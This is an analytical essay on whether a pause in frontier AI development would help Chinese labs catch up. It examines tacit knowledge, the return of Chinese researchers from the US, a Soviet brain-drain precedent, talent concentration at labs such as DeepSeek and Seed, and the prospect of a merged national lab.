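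The evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), includes interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers had well-established physics, the fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines. Their programs still left out important physics, and they thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25% of it. Full tests were too expensive and politically sensitive to run often, so designers relied on judgement to decide which results to trust. A newcomer with the right training in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't.

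Frontier labs have a similar problem, because results from small models don't always hold for large ones. Some faults appear only in full-sized runs, which are rare. If researchers develop judgement by working on many such runs, the American lead in chips has probably given American researchers more of it. A shortage of chips would then also cause a shortage of experienced researchers, which wouldn't show up in a headcount.

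Outsiders can also easily underestimate how hard this kind of work is. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. The Soviet and British programmes later tried to copy an American design but had to reinvent much of it.

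Still, both succeeded, as did three other countries besides the United States, generally without much personal contact with earlier programmes. So a lack of tacit knowledge slowed them down but didn't stop them. MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge: latecomers know roughly how hard the task is, can draw on experience from neighbouring industries, and may find a simpler design that is good enough. They also note that some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave the designers a motive to stress their need for tests.

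All three reasons apply to Chinese labs, which also have direct experience with trillion-parameter training runs. AI engineers also get much better feedback than bomb designers did. A nuclear explosion destroys the sensors near it, and designers couldn't put instruments inside a bomb without ruining it. An AI engineer can record almost any number inside a model, stop the run, return to a saved copy and try something else, as DeepSeek did when V4's loss jumped. Labs also publish working code. So experience probably matters less for AI than it did for bombs, and Chinese teams could gain it in much less than five or ten years.

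### Where Chinese teams match American ones

Chinese teams are at least as good at developing methods that save compute as any other teams that publish their research. They have also shown that they can keep very large training runs stable and do the cluster engineering those runs need. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that many graduates of Chinese universities already do frontier work at OpenAI and Meta, which suggests that these universities prepare researchers adequately for it.

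Kimi K3 is the best evidence that these skills can produce a strong model. At its release, it ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of knowledge work and second to Claude Fable 5 on another, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It also topped a web-coding leaderboard on which people compare results without knowing which model produced them. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* calls this the first time an open model beat every closed one on a blind coding benchmark.

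Chinese models tend to do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones, and one recent result fits this pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had models play timed games of the board game Risk. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 10 to 13 months older than Kimi. But timed play rewards speed as well as intelligence, and OpenAI's newer models also did worse than its older GPT-5.1, so this is only weak evidence of a 10 to 13 month lag.

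A model's score reflects its builders' skill, their compute and anything they learned from stronger models, for instance through distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* puts DeepSeek's model about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers may be better than their American counterparts if they got that close with far less compute and little help, but they may be worse if much of the model's performance came from distillation. Telling which is true would require giving Chinese and American teams the same chips, data and access to other models, and nobody has run that experiment.

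The evidence is scarcest on how well Chinese researchers choose experiments. Outsiders see the ideas that worked and almost none of the failures, so they can't tell whether a lab tried five ideas or five hundred to find a good one. This gap isn't very important for reaching the paused frontier, because Chinese teams have already shown most of the skills they would need, but it matters much more for the solo phase.

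## Who returns to China, and would a pause send more?

People who move to China can bring knowledge that labs don't publish, such as which experiments failed. About one in ten established Chinese researchers in the United States moved there between 2019 and 2025. That is a low rate, but it probably now amounts to around 50 people a year, and a few earlier returnees run some of China's leading AI teams. A pause would probably lead more researchers to move, and how many more would depend mostly on what work the paused labs could still offer.

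### Following 100 researchers for six years

The best evidence on who returns to China is a Carnegie Endowment study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Sheehan and Zhuang started with MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. They took the 100 who had earned their first degree in China and were working in the United States, and looked up where they worked six years later.

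| Position in 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| At a US company | 41 |
| Professor at a US university | 40 |
| Finishing a doctorate or postdoctoral work in the US | 6 |
| At a Chinese company or university | 10 |
| In another country | 3 |

Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD stayed long term, so 87 out of 100 is close to normal. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia (in an article republished by KrASIA) that he found this "honestly quite surprising" after years of tension between the two countries.

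The sample is small, with ten departures out of 100, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The period also includes the pandemic, when both governments restricted travel. Even in late 2025, the number of daily flights between the countries was less than 30% of its pre-pandemic level. Some people who wanted to move may have waited.

A bigger limitation is that the sample covers only people who were working or studying in the United States in 2019. It leaves out anyone who had gone home by then, and anyone who started a PhD later and went home right after finishing. New graduates are the most likely to move, because they have to find a job anyway.

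The share of Chinese AI researchers who return after training abroad seems to have risen. AI Domain News' *The Great AI Return* (2026), a blog post, cites a count by *The Economist* in which only 12% of those with overseas graduate degrees had returned in 2019. Data that City AM took from *The Economist* allow a rough estimate for 2025. About 60% of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees did their postgraduate study in China, and nearly 70% were in the country in 2025. If everyone who trained in China stayed, the other ten points came from the 40% who trained abroad, so about a quarter of that group had returned, roughly double the 2019 share. The figure would be higher if some of the home-trained researchers had left, but a fifth is also possible because the inputs are rounded.

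The same figures show that returnees are a small part of China's workforce. Roughly six in seven of the Chinese graduates working in China also did their postgraduate study there. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, 56% of elite researchers with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions in 2019 and 37% were at Chinese ones. By 2025, according to the Carnegie China study, 21% were in the United States and 69% were in China. Most of this change came from researchers who had stayed in China.

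### How a low exit rate can look like a wave

News reports in 2026, by contrast, gave the impression that many scientists were returning to China. In November, 凤凰网 summarized a Bloomberg article under a headline about AI geniuses going home in droves. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen high-profile Chinese scientists, across all fields, who had left prestigious American posts for top jobs in China by September. One was Chen Ye, a specialist in semiconductor quality control with nearly two decades in the industry, who joined Zhejiang University.

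Both pictures can be right, because news reports count people while Sheehan and Zhuang measured a rate:

returns per year = Chinese researchers in the US × share who leave for China each year

If 10% leave over six years, the yearly share is 1 − 0.9^(1/6), or about 1.7%. That share now applies to many more people. MacroPolo sampled 175 of the roughly 1,400 papers at the 2019 conference, so its 100 people represented perhaps 800. The Carnegie China study implies about 1,250 such people among the 2025 authors it could trace, or around 3,100 if the untraced authors were similar.

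| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors from Chinese universities working in the US | about 800 | about 3,100 |
| Departures for China per year at 1.7% | about 14 | about 53 |

The number of returnees could therefore have nearly quadrupled without any individual becoming more likely to leave. The old rate would produce roughly a few dozen notable returns a year, so a count of that size can't show whether the rate has risen or stayed the same. Because the sample is small, the expected number for 2025 could be anywhere from about 25 to 100. Many of those people would be junior, since NeurIPS authors include a lot of students, and the estimate excludes people at frontier companies who no longer publish.

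Retention can also stay high while the number of researchers moving to China grows. If the exit rate doubled, about 81 of every 100 researchers would still be outside China after six years. That would look like another American success, but China would be gaining more than 100 people a year.

Another popular statistic is of little use here. 凤凰网 cites education ministry figures showing that 570,600 Chinese students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back. Those figures cover every subject and level, and many of the students presumably never planned to emigrate.

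Research on scientists in general is more informative. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, counts 31 returning scientists in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States. The best performers among Chinese scientists in the United States became about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker ones, and returnees also helped the local scientists they worked with, neither of which a headcount measures.

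The ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample fit this pattern. Two founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies focused on AI, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

### What three returnees brought

Yang Zhilin is the best known of the ten. After graduating from Tsinghua, he earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Facebook's AI lab and Google Brain, and co-wrote two papers that influenced the development of large language models. 凤凰网 reports that when his doctoral adviser told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive said Yang could work in Apple's Beijing office. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot, which investors valued at $35 billion by the summer of 2026.

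Yang brought with him research judgement, contacts and the ability to build a team, and these were still useful when Moonshot released Kimi K3, about three years after he founded the company. He can't have brought that model's methods, because much of what any lab knew in 2023 was out of date by then.

Yao Shunyu's case is closer to what people worry about during a pause. He was a top researcher at OpenAI before he moved to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. A top researcher at a frontier lab presumably knows which approaches the lab tried and abandoned. Even without taking code or documents, he could save his new colleagues from repeating failed experiments. This knowledge is very valuable when new, but it loses value as the frontier advances.

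Before he went to China, Song-Chun Zhu ran one of the leading American AI labs, at the University of California, Los Angeles, with some of his funding from the Pentagon. According to a profile in The Guardian, he joined China's top political advisory body in 2023 and proposed that the country treat AI as urgently as a nuclear weapons programme. If officials listen to him, he may have more effect on how much money and computing power Chinese researchers get than on any particular model.

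These cases are among the most successful, and reporters rarely write about returnees whose startups fail. They also don't show that China needs returnees to reach the frontier, since more than half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers had worked only at Chinese institutions.

### Why people leave and why most stay

American policy has pushed Chinese students and researchers away for years. Sheehan and Zhuang trace the pressure to 2018, when the US government began restricting student visas and discussed banning Chinese students. Applicants waited so long for visa renewals that some didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, and many of those cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

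The pressure has since increased. Nikkei Asia reports that the Trump administration has tightened visas and begun revoking those of Chinese students with ties to China's government. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that researchers were afraid to leave the United States in case officials didn't let them back in. That fear discourages visits home and conference trips, but it can also keep people in the country because leaving feels irreversible.

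Suspicion within companies can also push Chinese researchers to leave. A second researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He went to Google, though, so researchers who leave a company for this reason don't necessarily leave the country.

China attracts researchers mainly because it now has good AI jobs. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma of Carnegie China describes a "formidable" industry built by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia that frontier work was possible in China too. ByteDance, Ant Group, Kuaishou and others had booths at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego to recruit students for jobs in China.

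Governments in China also pay people to return. RIETI's *China in Transition* describes the national Thousand Talents Plan, which dates from 2008, and competing local programmes. Shenzhen offers qualifying founders up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and a district of Beijing provides housing, offices and promises of capital. These sums might help someone start a company, but they are unlikely to sway a senior researcher who is already very well paid at an American lab.

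Guo Yichen, a founder who studied at Berkeley and Harvard and now splits his time between Singapore and Beijing, told Bloomberg that Chinese investors, local governments and customers value his background more than Silicon Valley ever would. He also wanted to be near his family. A researcher who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then joined the Chinese company Z.ai said he went back for his wife.

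According to 凤凰网, Guo said that some of his peers had given up on startups and joined large companies for steady pay and plenty of compute. So the supply of chips affects where people work as well as what they can do there. A worse compute shortage would probably make it harder for Chinese labs to attract returnees.

These motives are hard to separate, because the same person may want better work, fewer visa problems and a life near ageing parents. But the pressures to leave were already strong between 2019 and 2025, and 87 of the 100 researchers still stayed. Many had good jobs by then, and probably families and permanent residence. Visa rules should matter more for students, who have less to give up by leaving and would be hurt more by a visa refusal.

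This fits a prediction in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects elite researchers, founders and executives to still be able to cross borders, while travel scrutiny and security reviews hold back students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. If Li is right, a Chinese lab might still hire a famous scientist but struggle to hire the engineers who know how to keep very large training runs going.

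### China recruits few foreigners

China has also tried to attract people from other countries. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants, both introduced in the past two years, while the Trump administration was making it harder for American companies to hire from abroad. The results have been poor, and for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

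That ratio probably compares Chinese people working in America with Americans working in China. Applied to the Carnegie sample, it would give about 40 Americans in China, which is plausible because only 118 of the 4,174 researchers there had a first degree from outside China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the ratio as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, which could be misread as a yearly return rate of 3%.

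The figures may not reflect recent policy. IANS notes that many people in the data chose where to study or work several years ago, before the latest American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding. An Indian student choosing a doctoral programme in 2026 may decide differently, but that choice won't show up in conference papers for some time. For now, the great majority of the people a pause might send to China came from there.

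### What a pause would change

A pause would weaken one of the main reasons to work in the United States. People who joined an American lab to build the most capable models in the world could no longer do that there, and the country that refused to pause would be the obvious place to continue. Some would be bored, some would think the pause was a mistake, and some would be on teams that no longer had a purpose.

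Each departure would also help China more than it does today. An insider's knowledge of a lab's methods normally goes out of date within months because the lab keeps improving them. During a pause the frontier would not advance, so a researcher who left a year in would still know roughly what it took to build the best American model, which China might still be trying to match. The effect would be largest in the catch-up phase.

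On the other hand, most people at a paused lab would still have plenty to do. During a pause on more capable models, a company could still serve its existing ones, make them cheaper to run or build products with them. Safety research would also need many more people if the purpose of the pause was to give it time. Much of this work uses the same skills as capabilities research, including training models and designing reinforcement learning tasks.

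If the paused labs stopped their largest training runs, they could give some of those chips to safety researchers, and American labs have far more chips than Chinese ones. For somebody who mainly wants to run large, interesting experiments, a paused American lab could well be a better place than a Chinese lab at the frontier. But if the American labs instead used every spare chip to serve paying customers, their researchers would have much more reason to leave.

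Researchers' decisions would also depend on how long they expected the pause to last. Few would move their families to China because of a six-month halt, especially if they owned shares in their employer. Companies could give them another reason to stay by offering bonuses paid only when the pause ended. An indefinite pause would offer no obvious reward for waiting. If the pause bound only the largest labs, researchers would still have many other potential employers in the United States, so some who quit would never consider China.

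Governments could also forbid people with frontier knowledge from working for the holdout, perhaps for a fixed period. This could deter people who had property in the United States or wanted to return there one day, but it would do little to deter a Chinese citizen who had gone home for good. A rule aimed at Chinese nationals could also backfire, because suspicion is already one reason they leave, and some might go before the rule took effect.

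Researchers who believe that advanced AI is dangerous would be reluctant to help the one country still racing, whatever their nationality, but others might feel that they were helping their own country catch up. Those who left for China would probably be the least worried about the risks, which could make AI development there less careful.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The closest precedent is what happened to Soviet scientists when they lost state support. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. By 1999 many thousands of scientists had emigrated, and Russia had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times. Conditions were desperate even in the weapons laboratories. According to a memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre killed himself in 1996, when his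 staff had gone more than five months without pay.

Western governments feared that some of these people would sell their knowledge to states such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia therefore set up the International Science and Technology Centers (ISTC), which began work in 1994. The ISTC gave competitive grants for civilian research to teams that had to include some weapons researchers. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by the end of 2007 the ISTC had funded 2,578 proposals with 69,218 participants, at a total cost of $785.2 million. That is only about $11,300 per participant over 14 years, but it was enough to matter because Russian salaries had collapsed.

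To find out whether the grants worked, the US State Department paid for a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. A Russian polling firm, ROMIR, interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at about 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. The sample included scientists chosen at random from lists of ISTC grant recipients and rejected applicants, plus scientists who had never applied. Because applicants were overrepresented, Gerber and Ball weighted the answers to match the wider population of scientists at such institutes. Only 7.4% of those contacted refused to take part.

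Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, report that a fifth of the participants would consider working in such a state. Ball gave more detail in a lecture summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

| Group | Would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea |
|---|---|
| All scientists surveyed | 21% |
| Received a Western grant | 12% |
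| Never received a Western grant | 25% |

Older scientists, women and people near Moscow were less willing to go. Past work on weapons made no difference either way.

Ball concluded that the programmes work. The gap is large, but part of it may have other causes. Scientists who won Western grants may already have been more successful, or more attached to the West. A 2005 conference paper on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports a result that counts against the first explanation. Scientists had to compete for Russian grants too, yet those grants did not make them any less willing to leave. But Russian grants also tended to be small. And the interviewers told everybody that the survey was meant to evaluate Western aid, so people who depended on that aid had a good reason to give the answer its funders wanted.

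The survey also undercounted scientists who were willing to move, because ROMIR had to replace 130 selected scientists who were working abroad or far away. It left out nuclear weapons designers at the sites of Russia's atomic energy ministry, which refused access. The 602 interviews took place at open institutes, which did civilian as well as military research.

The comparison with an AI pause is loose, and the differences don't all point the same way. Two of them suggest that fewer researchers would leave. American AI researchers are well paid, so they would lack the Russians' strongest motive for leaving. Many could also carry on with closely related work, whereas a bomb designer might have had to start again in another field.

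The survey asked Russians about moving to poor, isolated countries. Moving to China is much more attractive for a researcher from Beijing, who would be going home to one of the two best places in the world to do AI research. When leading Russian scientists did emigrate, many went to the United States and Europe because the good laboratories were there, and China's AI laboratories make it more like those destinations. National loyalty also helped the West in Russia's case, because it gave scientists a reason not to arm other states. Among Chinese researchers, it would be more likely to help China, the holdout.

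The ISTC is still a useful model for a pause if the offer fits what people want. A small grant could persuade a Russian physicist to stay because the alternative was poverty. An AI researcher who already has a high salary would probably care more about an ambitious project and enough chips to carry it out.

### How many might go

The table uses the Russian answers and the American follow-up to estimate a rough range of departures. It applies different departure rates to the roughly 3,100 elite researchers from Chinese universities who work in the United States, and compares the results with the roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors in China.

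| Share leaving in the first year of a pause | People | Increase in China's elite researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the average rate for 2019–2025 | about 53 | 0.5% |
| 5%, about three times that rate | about 155 | 1.5% |
| 12%, as willing as Russians with Western grants | about 370 | 3.6% |
| 25%, as willing as Russians without them | about 775 | 7.5% |

The figures in the last two rows are probably much too high, because they assume that everyone who would consider leaving goes at once. Even with those figures, China's headcount would barely change. A threefold rise in departures seems a reasonable guess for a long pause in which the labs made some effort to keep people, though the data don't determine the exact figure.

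New graduates could add to this. If around 30% of the 3,100 are still students and a quarter of those finish each year, about 230 enter the job market annually. If a pause led American labs to hire fewer of them, and half went home instead of a quarter, China would gain almost 60 more people a year, about as many as if the overall exit rate doubled. Paused labs could therefore lose many potential recruits to China by freezing hiring, even if they kept all their existing staff.

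The number of people who leave frontier labs matters more than either total. A lab with 1,000 people working on frontier models (an invented number) would have 150 with a Chinese degree if their share were 15%, as it is among GPT-5's contributors. If 5% of those 150 left for China, that would be seven or eight people. Together they would add little to what one of them could explain if they all had the same specialty. But if they included people who had prepared the data, run the reinforcement learning and kept the cluster working, they could fill many of the gaps that published papers leave and might shorten the catch-up phase by months.

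## How concentrated is top talent in a few Chinese labs?

Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to train large models from scratch. At DeepSeek, the lab whose researchers are best documented, 31 people have worked on every one of its main papers. Each lab could therefore suffer if it lost a few people. China as a whole is less exposed, because many who leave one Chinese lab join another.

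### The labs and their headcounts

A recruiter named Allen, whom 凤凰网 quoted in November 2026, estimated that only about a dozen Chinese companies can keep investing in pretraining. This is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Allen also said that vacancies for people who build general-purpose models had fallen noticeably that year, while robotics, video generation and other newer fields were hiring. The estimate is one person's impression of the market, but it is plausible given what pretraining costs.

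The best-known of these labs are DeepSeek, ByteDance's Seed division, Alibaba's Qwen team, Tencent's Hunyuan team, and the startups Moonshot, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax. Headcounts are available for four of them, but they measure different things.

| Lab | People | Date | Who the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Seed | about 1,000 | December 2026 | The whole research division |
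| Zhipu | about 800 | Mid-2025 | All employees |
| DeepSeek | 356 | April 2026 | Everyone credited on seven main papers |
| MiniMax | 385 | September 2025 | All employees, nearly 74% of them in research and development |

The Seed figure comes from 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, the Zhipu figure from Caixin Global (2026) and the MiniMax figure from Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025), which reports on the company's share prospectus. MiniMax had about 280 people in research and development, and the average age across the company was 29. Moonshot's reported application to list in Hong Kong is confidential, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), so it doesn't provide a public headcount. There are also no good figures for the Qwen and Hunyuan teams.

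Seed looks much bigger than the others partly because it covers more fields, including video, speech, robots and protein design, so its language model team is much smaller than 1,000. But Seed has grown very fast. Before 2023, only about ten people in ByteDance's language research group worked on large language models. The company then hired heavily, including from Google and Alibaba, so Seed grew partly by taking researchers from other labs.

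Zhipu's workforce, by contrast, shrank from about 1,000 to about 800 by mid-2025, while its research and development costs nearly doubled to 1.6 billion yuan for the half-year. It spent 1.15 billion yuan of that on computing services, far more than it spent on researchers. It kept releasing new models with fewer staff.

Author lists allow a rough comparison with the United States. OpenAI's o1 report lists 265 people, not many more than the 223 on DeepSeek's first five papers. But this probably overstates DeepSeek's relative size, because its papers cover more than a year of work, while the o1 report covers one model and leaves out anyone at OpenAI who was working on something else. The total headcounts of American companies would be a worse guide, since they include people in sales, support and product design.

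### DeepSeek's 31 regulars

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*, Zegart and Johnston counted 31 people who appeared on all five of DeepSeek's early papers, 50 who appeared on four, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one. The Hoover Institution repeated the count in 2026 with two more papers and again found 31 people on all seven.

Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, although the update's stricter rule for including authors might have changed the membership slightly. If so, DeepSeek was still crediting its entire original core in April 2026, 15 months after it released R1. Allen also described DeepSeek and Moonshot as more stable than the big companies. He said hardly any of DeepSeek's core members had left to start companies, and the first had done so only very recently.

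The 31 are about 9% of all authors, but appearing on every paper reflects long service more than importance. The group excludes any brilliant engineer who joined in 2025 but can include someone who has done the same routine job since the beginning. Adding the people who appeared on four of the first five papers expands the core to 81.

DeepSeek also seems to depend less on individual star researchers than OpenAI does. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* describes DeepSeek's core team as uniformly strong, whereas a few researchers with very high citation counts stand out at OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because citations are a poor measure of who keeps a training run working. But if DeepSeek does depend less on a few people, one resignation would probably do less damage there.

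### Who left in 2026

The big companies have been much less stable. The Chinese outlet Tech Planet counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff over the past year and warned that its count was incomplete. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) presents these as departures from leading internet firms, but Tech Planet's count also included moves at AI startups.

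ByteDance had the most visible losses. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. DoNews' *字节Seed* dates the first report of these figures to April 2026, so they mostly describe 2025 and don't include departures in the summer or autumn of 2026. If Seed had about 1,000 people throughout, it lost around 7% of them. Allen thinks ByteDance's departures attract attention partly because its AI workforce is so large.

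Departures can seriously damage one group even when the overall rate is low. The people who went to Tencent worked on training infrastructure and data, and included the head of Seed's visual AI platform. If most of the 30 came from a few teams, those teams may have lost much of their experience at once.

Alibaba lost Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen, who founded a company to build AI agents. Qwen's head of post-training (the stage after pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning) left around the same time. Tencent gained many people but also lost some. In July it merged its language and multimodal departments under Yao Shunyu, the former OpenAI researcher. By November one senior scientist had resigned after less than nine months, and the former head of the multimodal department was also leaving. The merger may have caused these departures, but the timing alone isn't enough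 to show that.

### What high pay says about scarcity

Companies are paying a lot for experience. Late in 2025, one large company offered core staff at leading model developers triple their salaries. One startup responded by raising its key people's pay to around 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million). Allen says core members of Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot can now earn that much in cash and options three to five years after graduating. He adds that a rival would have to offer 20 million yuan to attract one from DeepSeek.

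ByteDance also uses shares to keep people. Seed has its own share grants, separate from those of the rest of the company, and 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) reports that ByteDance has relied more on the rising value of its options. People have continued to leave, often because investors will fund them. By April 2026, more than 30 AI companies founded by former ByteDance employees had raised money.

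A shortage of compute could also produce these salaries, so they don't show that talent is China's binding limit. The more a lab spends on compute, the more it should be willing to pay someone who uses it efficiently. In early 2025, Zhipu was spending about 2.3 billion yuan a year on computing services, so a researcher who cost 20 million yuan would pay for themselves by making that compute 0.9% more productive.

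The salaries show that companies don't regard researchers as interchangeable. Allen said that during the boom a candidate who scored 60 or 70 out of 100 could get an offer, but that companies now want people who score 80 or 90. They especially want people who joined a top team straight from university and then worked on a project from start to finish.

### How moves spread know-how and break up teams

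When someone moves from one Chinese lab to another, their know-how stays in China. The new employer gains most of what the person knows, and the old one keeps the code, the records and the colleagues who worked on the same project. After enough moves, several labs can do what only one could do before, so the country depends less on any single team.

Huang Wenhao's career shows how much experience one person can take from lab to lab. He worked on dialogue systems at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, then moved to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. He later co-founded the startup 01.AI, where he led the training of a model that once topped a global ranking of open models. In 2024 he joined Seed, where he later ran model evaluation. When he left in autumn 2026, people familiar with his plans expected him to start a company.

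Departing researchers sometimes take their knowledge abroad. Jiang Lu worked on video generation at Google, joined ByteDance in 2024 and left for Apple the following year. DoNews reports that several of the seven core researchers who had left Seed by November 2025 went to Meta or Apple.

Teams lose time when researchers move. A new arrival has to learn an unfamiliar codebase and find out whom to ask, while the old team has to redistribute work mid-project. Many founders also stop working on general-purpose models, the work that would matter most in a pause, and tend to build agents, robots or tools for particular industries instead. But they would still be in China, and the government or a rich company could try to bring them back.

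### What a lab loses with a star

The best evidence on losing outstanding researchers comes from biology. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. Sudden deaths are more useful to study than resignations because they have little to do with how the scientist's work was going, while people often resign when a project is already failing.

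The economists compared each of the stars' coauthors at American medical schools with a similar scientist whose star collaborator hadn't died. After a star died, the coauthors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and stayed lower. It fell more for coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's. Coauthors whose star had good connections to research funders didn't see a larger drop, so losing the star's ideas seems to have hurt coauthors more than losing the star's influence.

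The stars had an average of 47 coauthors each, so a 5–8% fall in the coauthors' output was about equal to two to four of them stopping work, on top of the loss of the star's own output. If a whole AI lab slowed down by the same percentage, it would need roughly three to four and a half extra weeks to do a year's work.

An AI lab could lose more than that, because the coauthors in the study mostly ran their own laboratories, whereas everyone at an AI lab depends on the same few training runs. If the only person who understands part of the training system resigns, hundreds of people may have to wait for somebody else to learn it. But a researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, may well go to another Chinese lab, so China loses less than the lab does.

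Losing a star scientist can even help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) studied 452 life scientists who died prematurely. Their collaborators published much less in the affected fields, but scientists who had never worked with them published 8.6% more on average. A dominant scientist may discourage others from entering the field with different ideas. If AI works the same way, a lab with one revered technical leader may ignore good ideas that it would try under somebody else.

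Losing a few top researchers would probably delay a Chinese lab by weeks or a few months, and China as a whole by less. Losing most of DeepSeek's core team at once would be far worse, but nothing like that has happened.

### Merging the labs

China's government could respond to a pause by combining the labs into one national project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants an early American pause, described such a project in *Why America Wins*. In its scenario, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and almost finishes by 2027. The project then has 10% of the world's advanced AI compute, out of the 15% that the group thinks China has, while the leading American company has 15–20%. The group considers these assumptions generous to China. As of late 2026, China's labs were still competing for each other's staff.

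Pooling would give one team many more chips, though China's total would stay the same. The group put DeepSeek's share at barely 1% of the world's compute, so a project built around DeepSeek would have about ten times as much as DeepSeek had alone. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one lab to match American capabilities. It projects that a single frontier training run will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. A pause would keep that requirement from growing while China caught up.

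A tenfold increase in compute wouldn't make research ten times as fast. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Those two numbers fit a simple rule:

increase in research speed = (increase in compute)^0.51

By this rule, ten times the compute would make research about 3.2 times as fast. But DeepSeek is the wrong baseline if another Chinese lab already has much more compute and would otherwise lead. The nine-to-one compute gap between the two countries is much wider than the gap between their leading labs, so a top Chinese lab's share of its country's compute must already be about 2.6 times its American counterpart's share. If, for illustration, the American lab had 10% of America's compute, the Chinese lab would have 26% of China's. Raising that share to two-thirds, as in the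 AI Futures scenario, would make the Chinese lab's research only about 1.6 times as fast.

The merged project would also gain people. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's specialists in attention could work on the same design, and nobody would need to repeat an experiment that had already failed at another lab. Sharing failures would probably help more than sharing successful methods, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish many of those.

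Large teams are hard to coordinate, as Seed has found with only 1,000 people. 雷峰网 reports that when Wu Yonghui arrived from Google to run Seed's model research in 2025, he spoke to more than 100 core researchers and found that its groups worked together poorly. He got them to share data and code, and some teams that had met every three months began reporting monthly. Later that year, training of a new model became unstable as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months fixing the problem. A national project would face the same difficulties in combining the staff, codebases and leaders of several rival companies.

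A merged national lab would also lose the benefits of competition. ByteDance once had two groups developing video generation in different ways. Its researchers later disagreed about whether the next video model should have 100 billion parameters or at least 200 billion, which would cost more and might fail. Senior managers chose the larger model. When a single company makes a bad choice, its rivals can make a better one, but a national project might commit most of the country's compute to the mistake. A merged lab would also have had less reason to question a successful design, as Moonshot did when it used half as many attention heads as DeepSeek.

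A national project could also lose researchers to resignation. It would probably be secretive, and the AI Futures Project expects many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and took away their phones. Many also hold shares or options in their employers. Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong and Moonshot wants to be, so a forced merger could remove much of their best researchers' reason to stay. However, researchers who quit would have few alternatives. No other Chinese lab could offer frontier work once the government had taken most of the chips, and a pause would have stopped such work in the United States.

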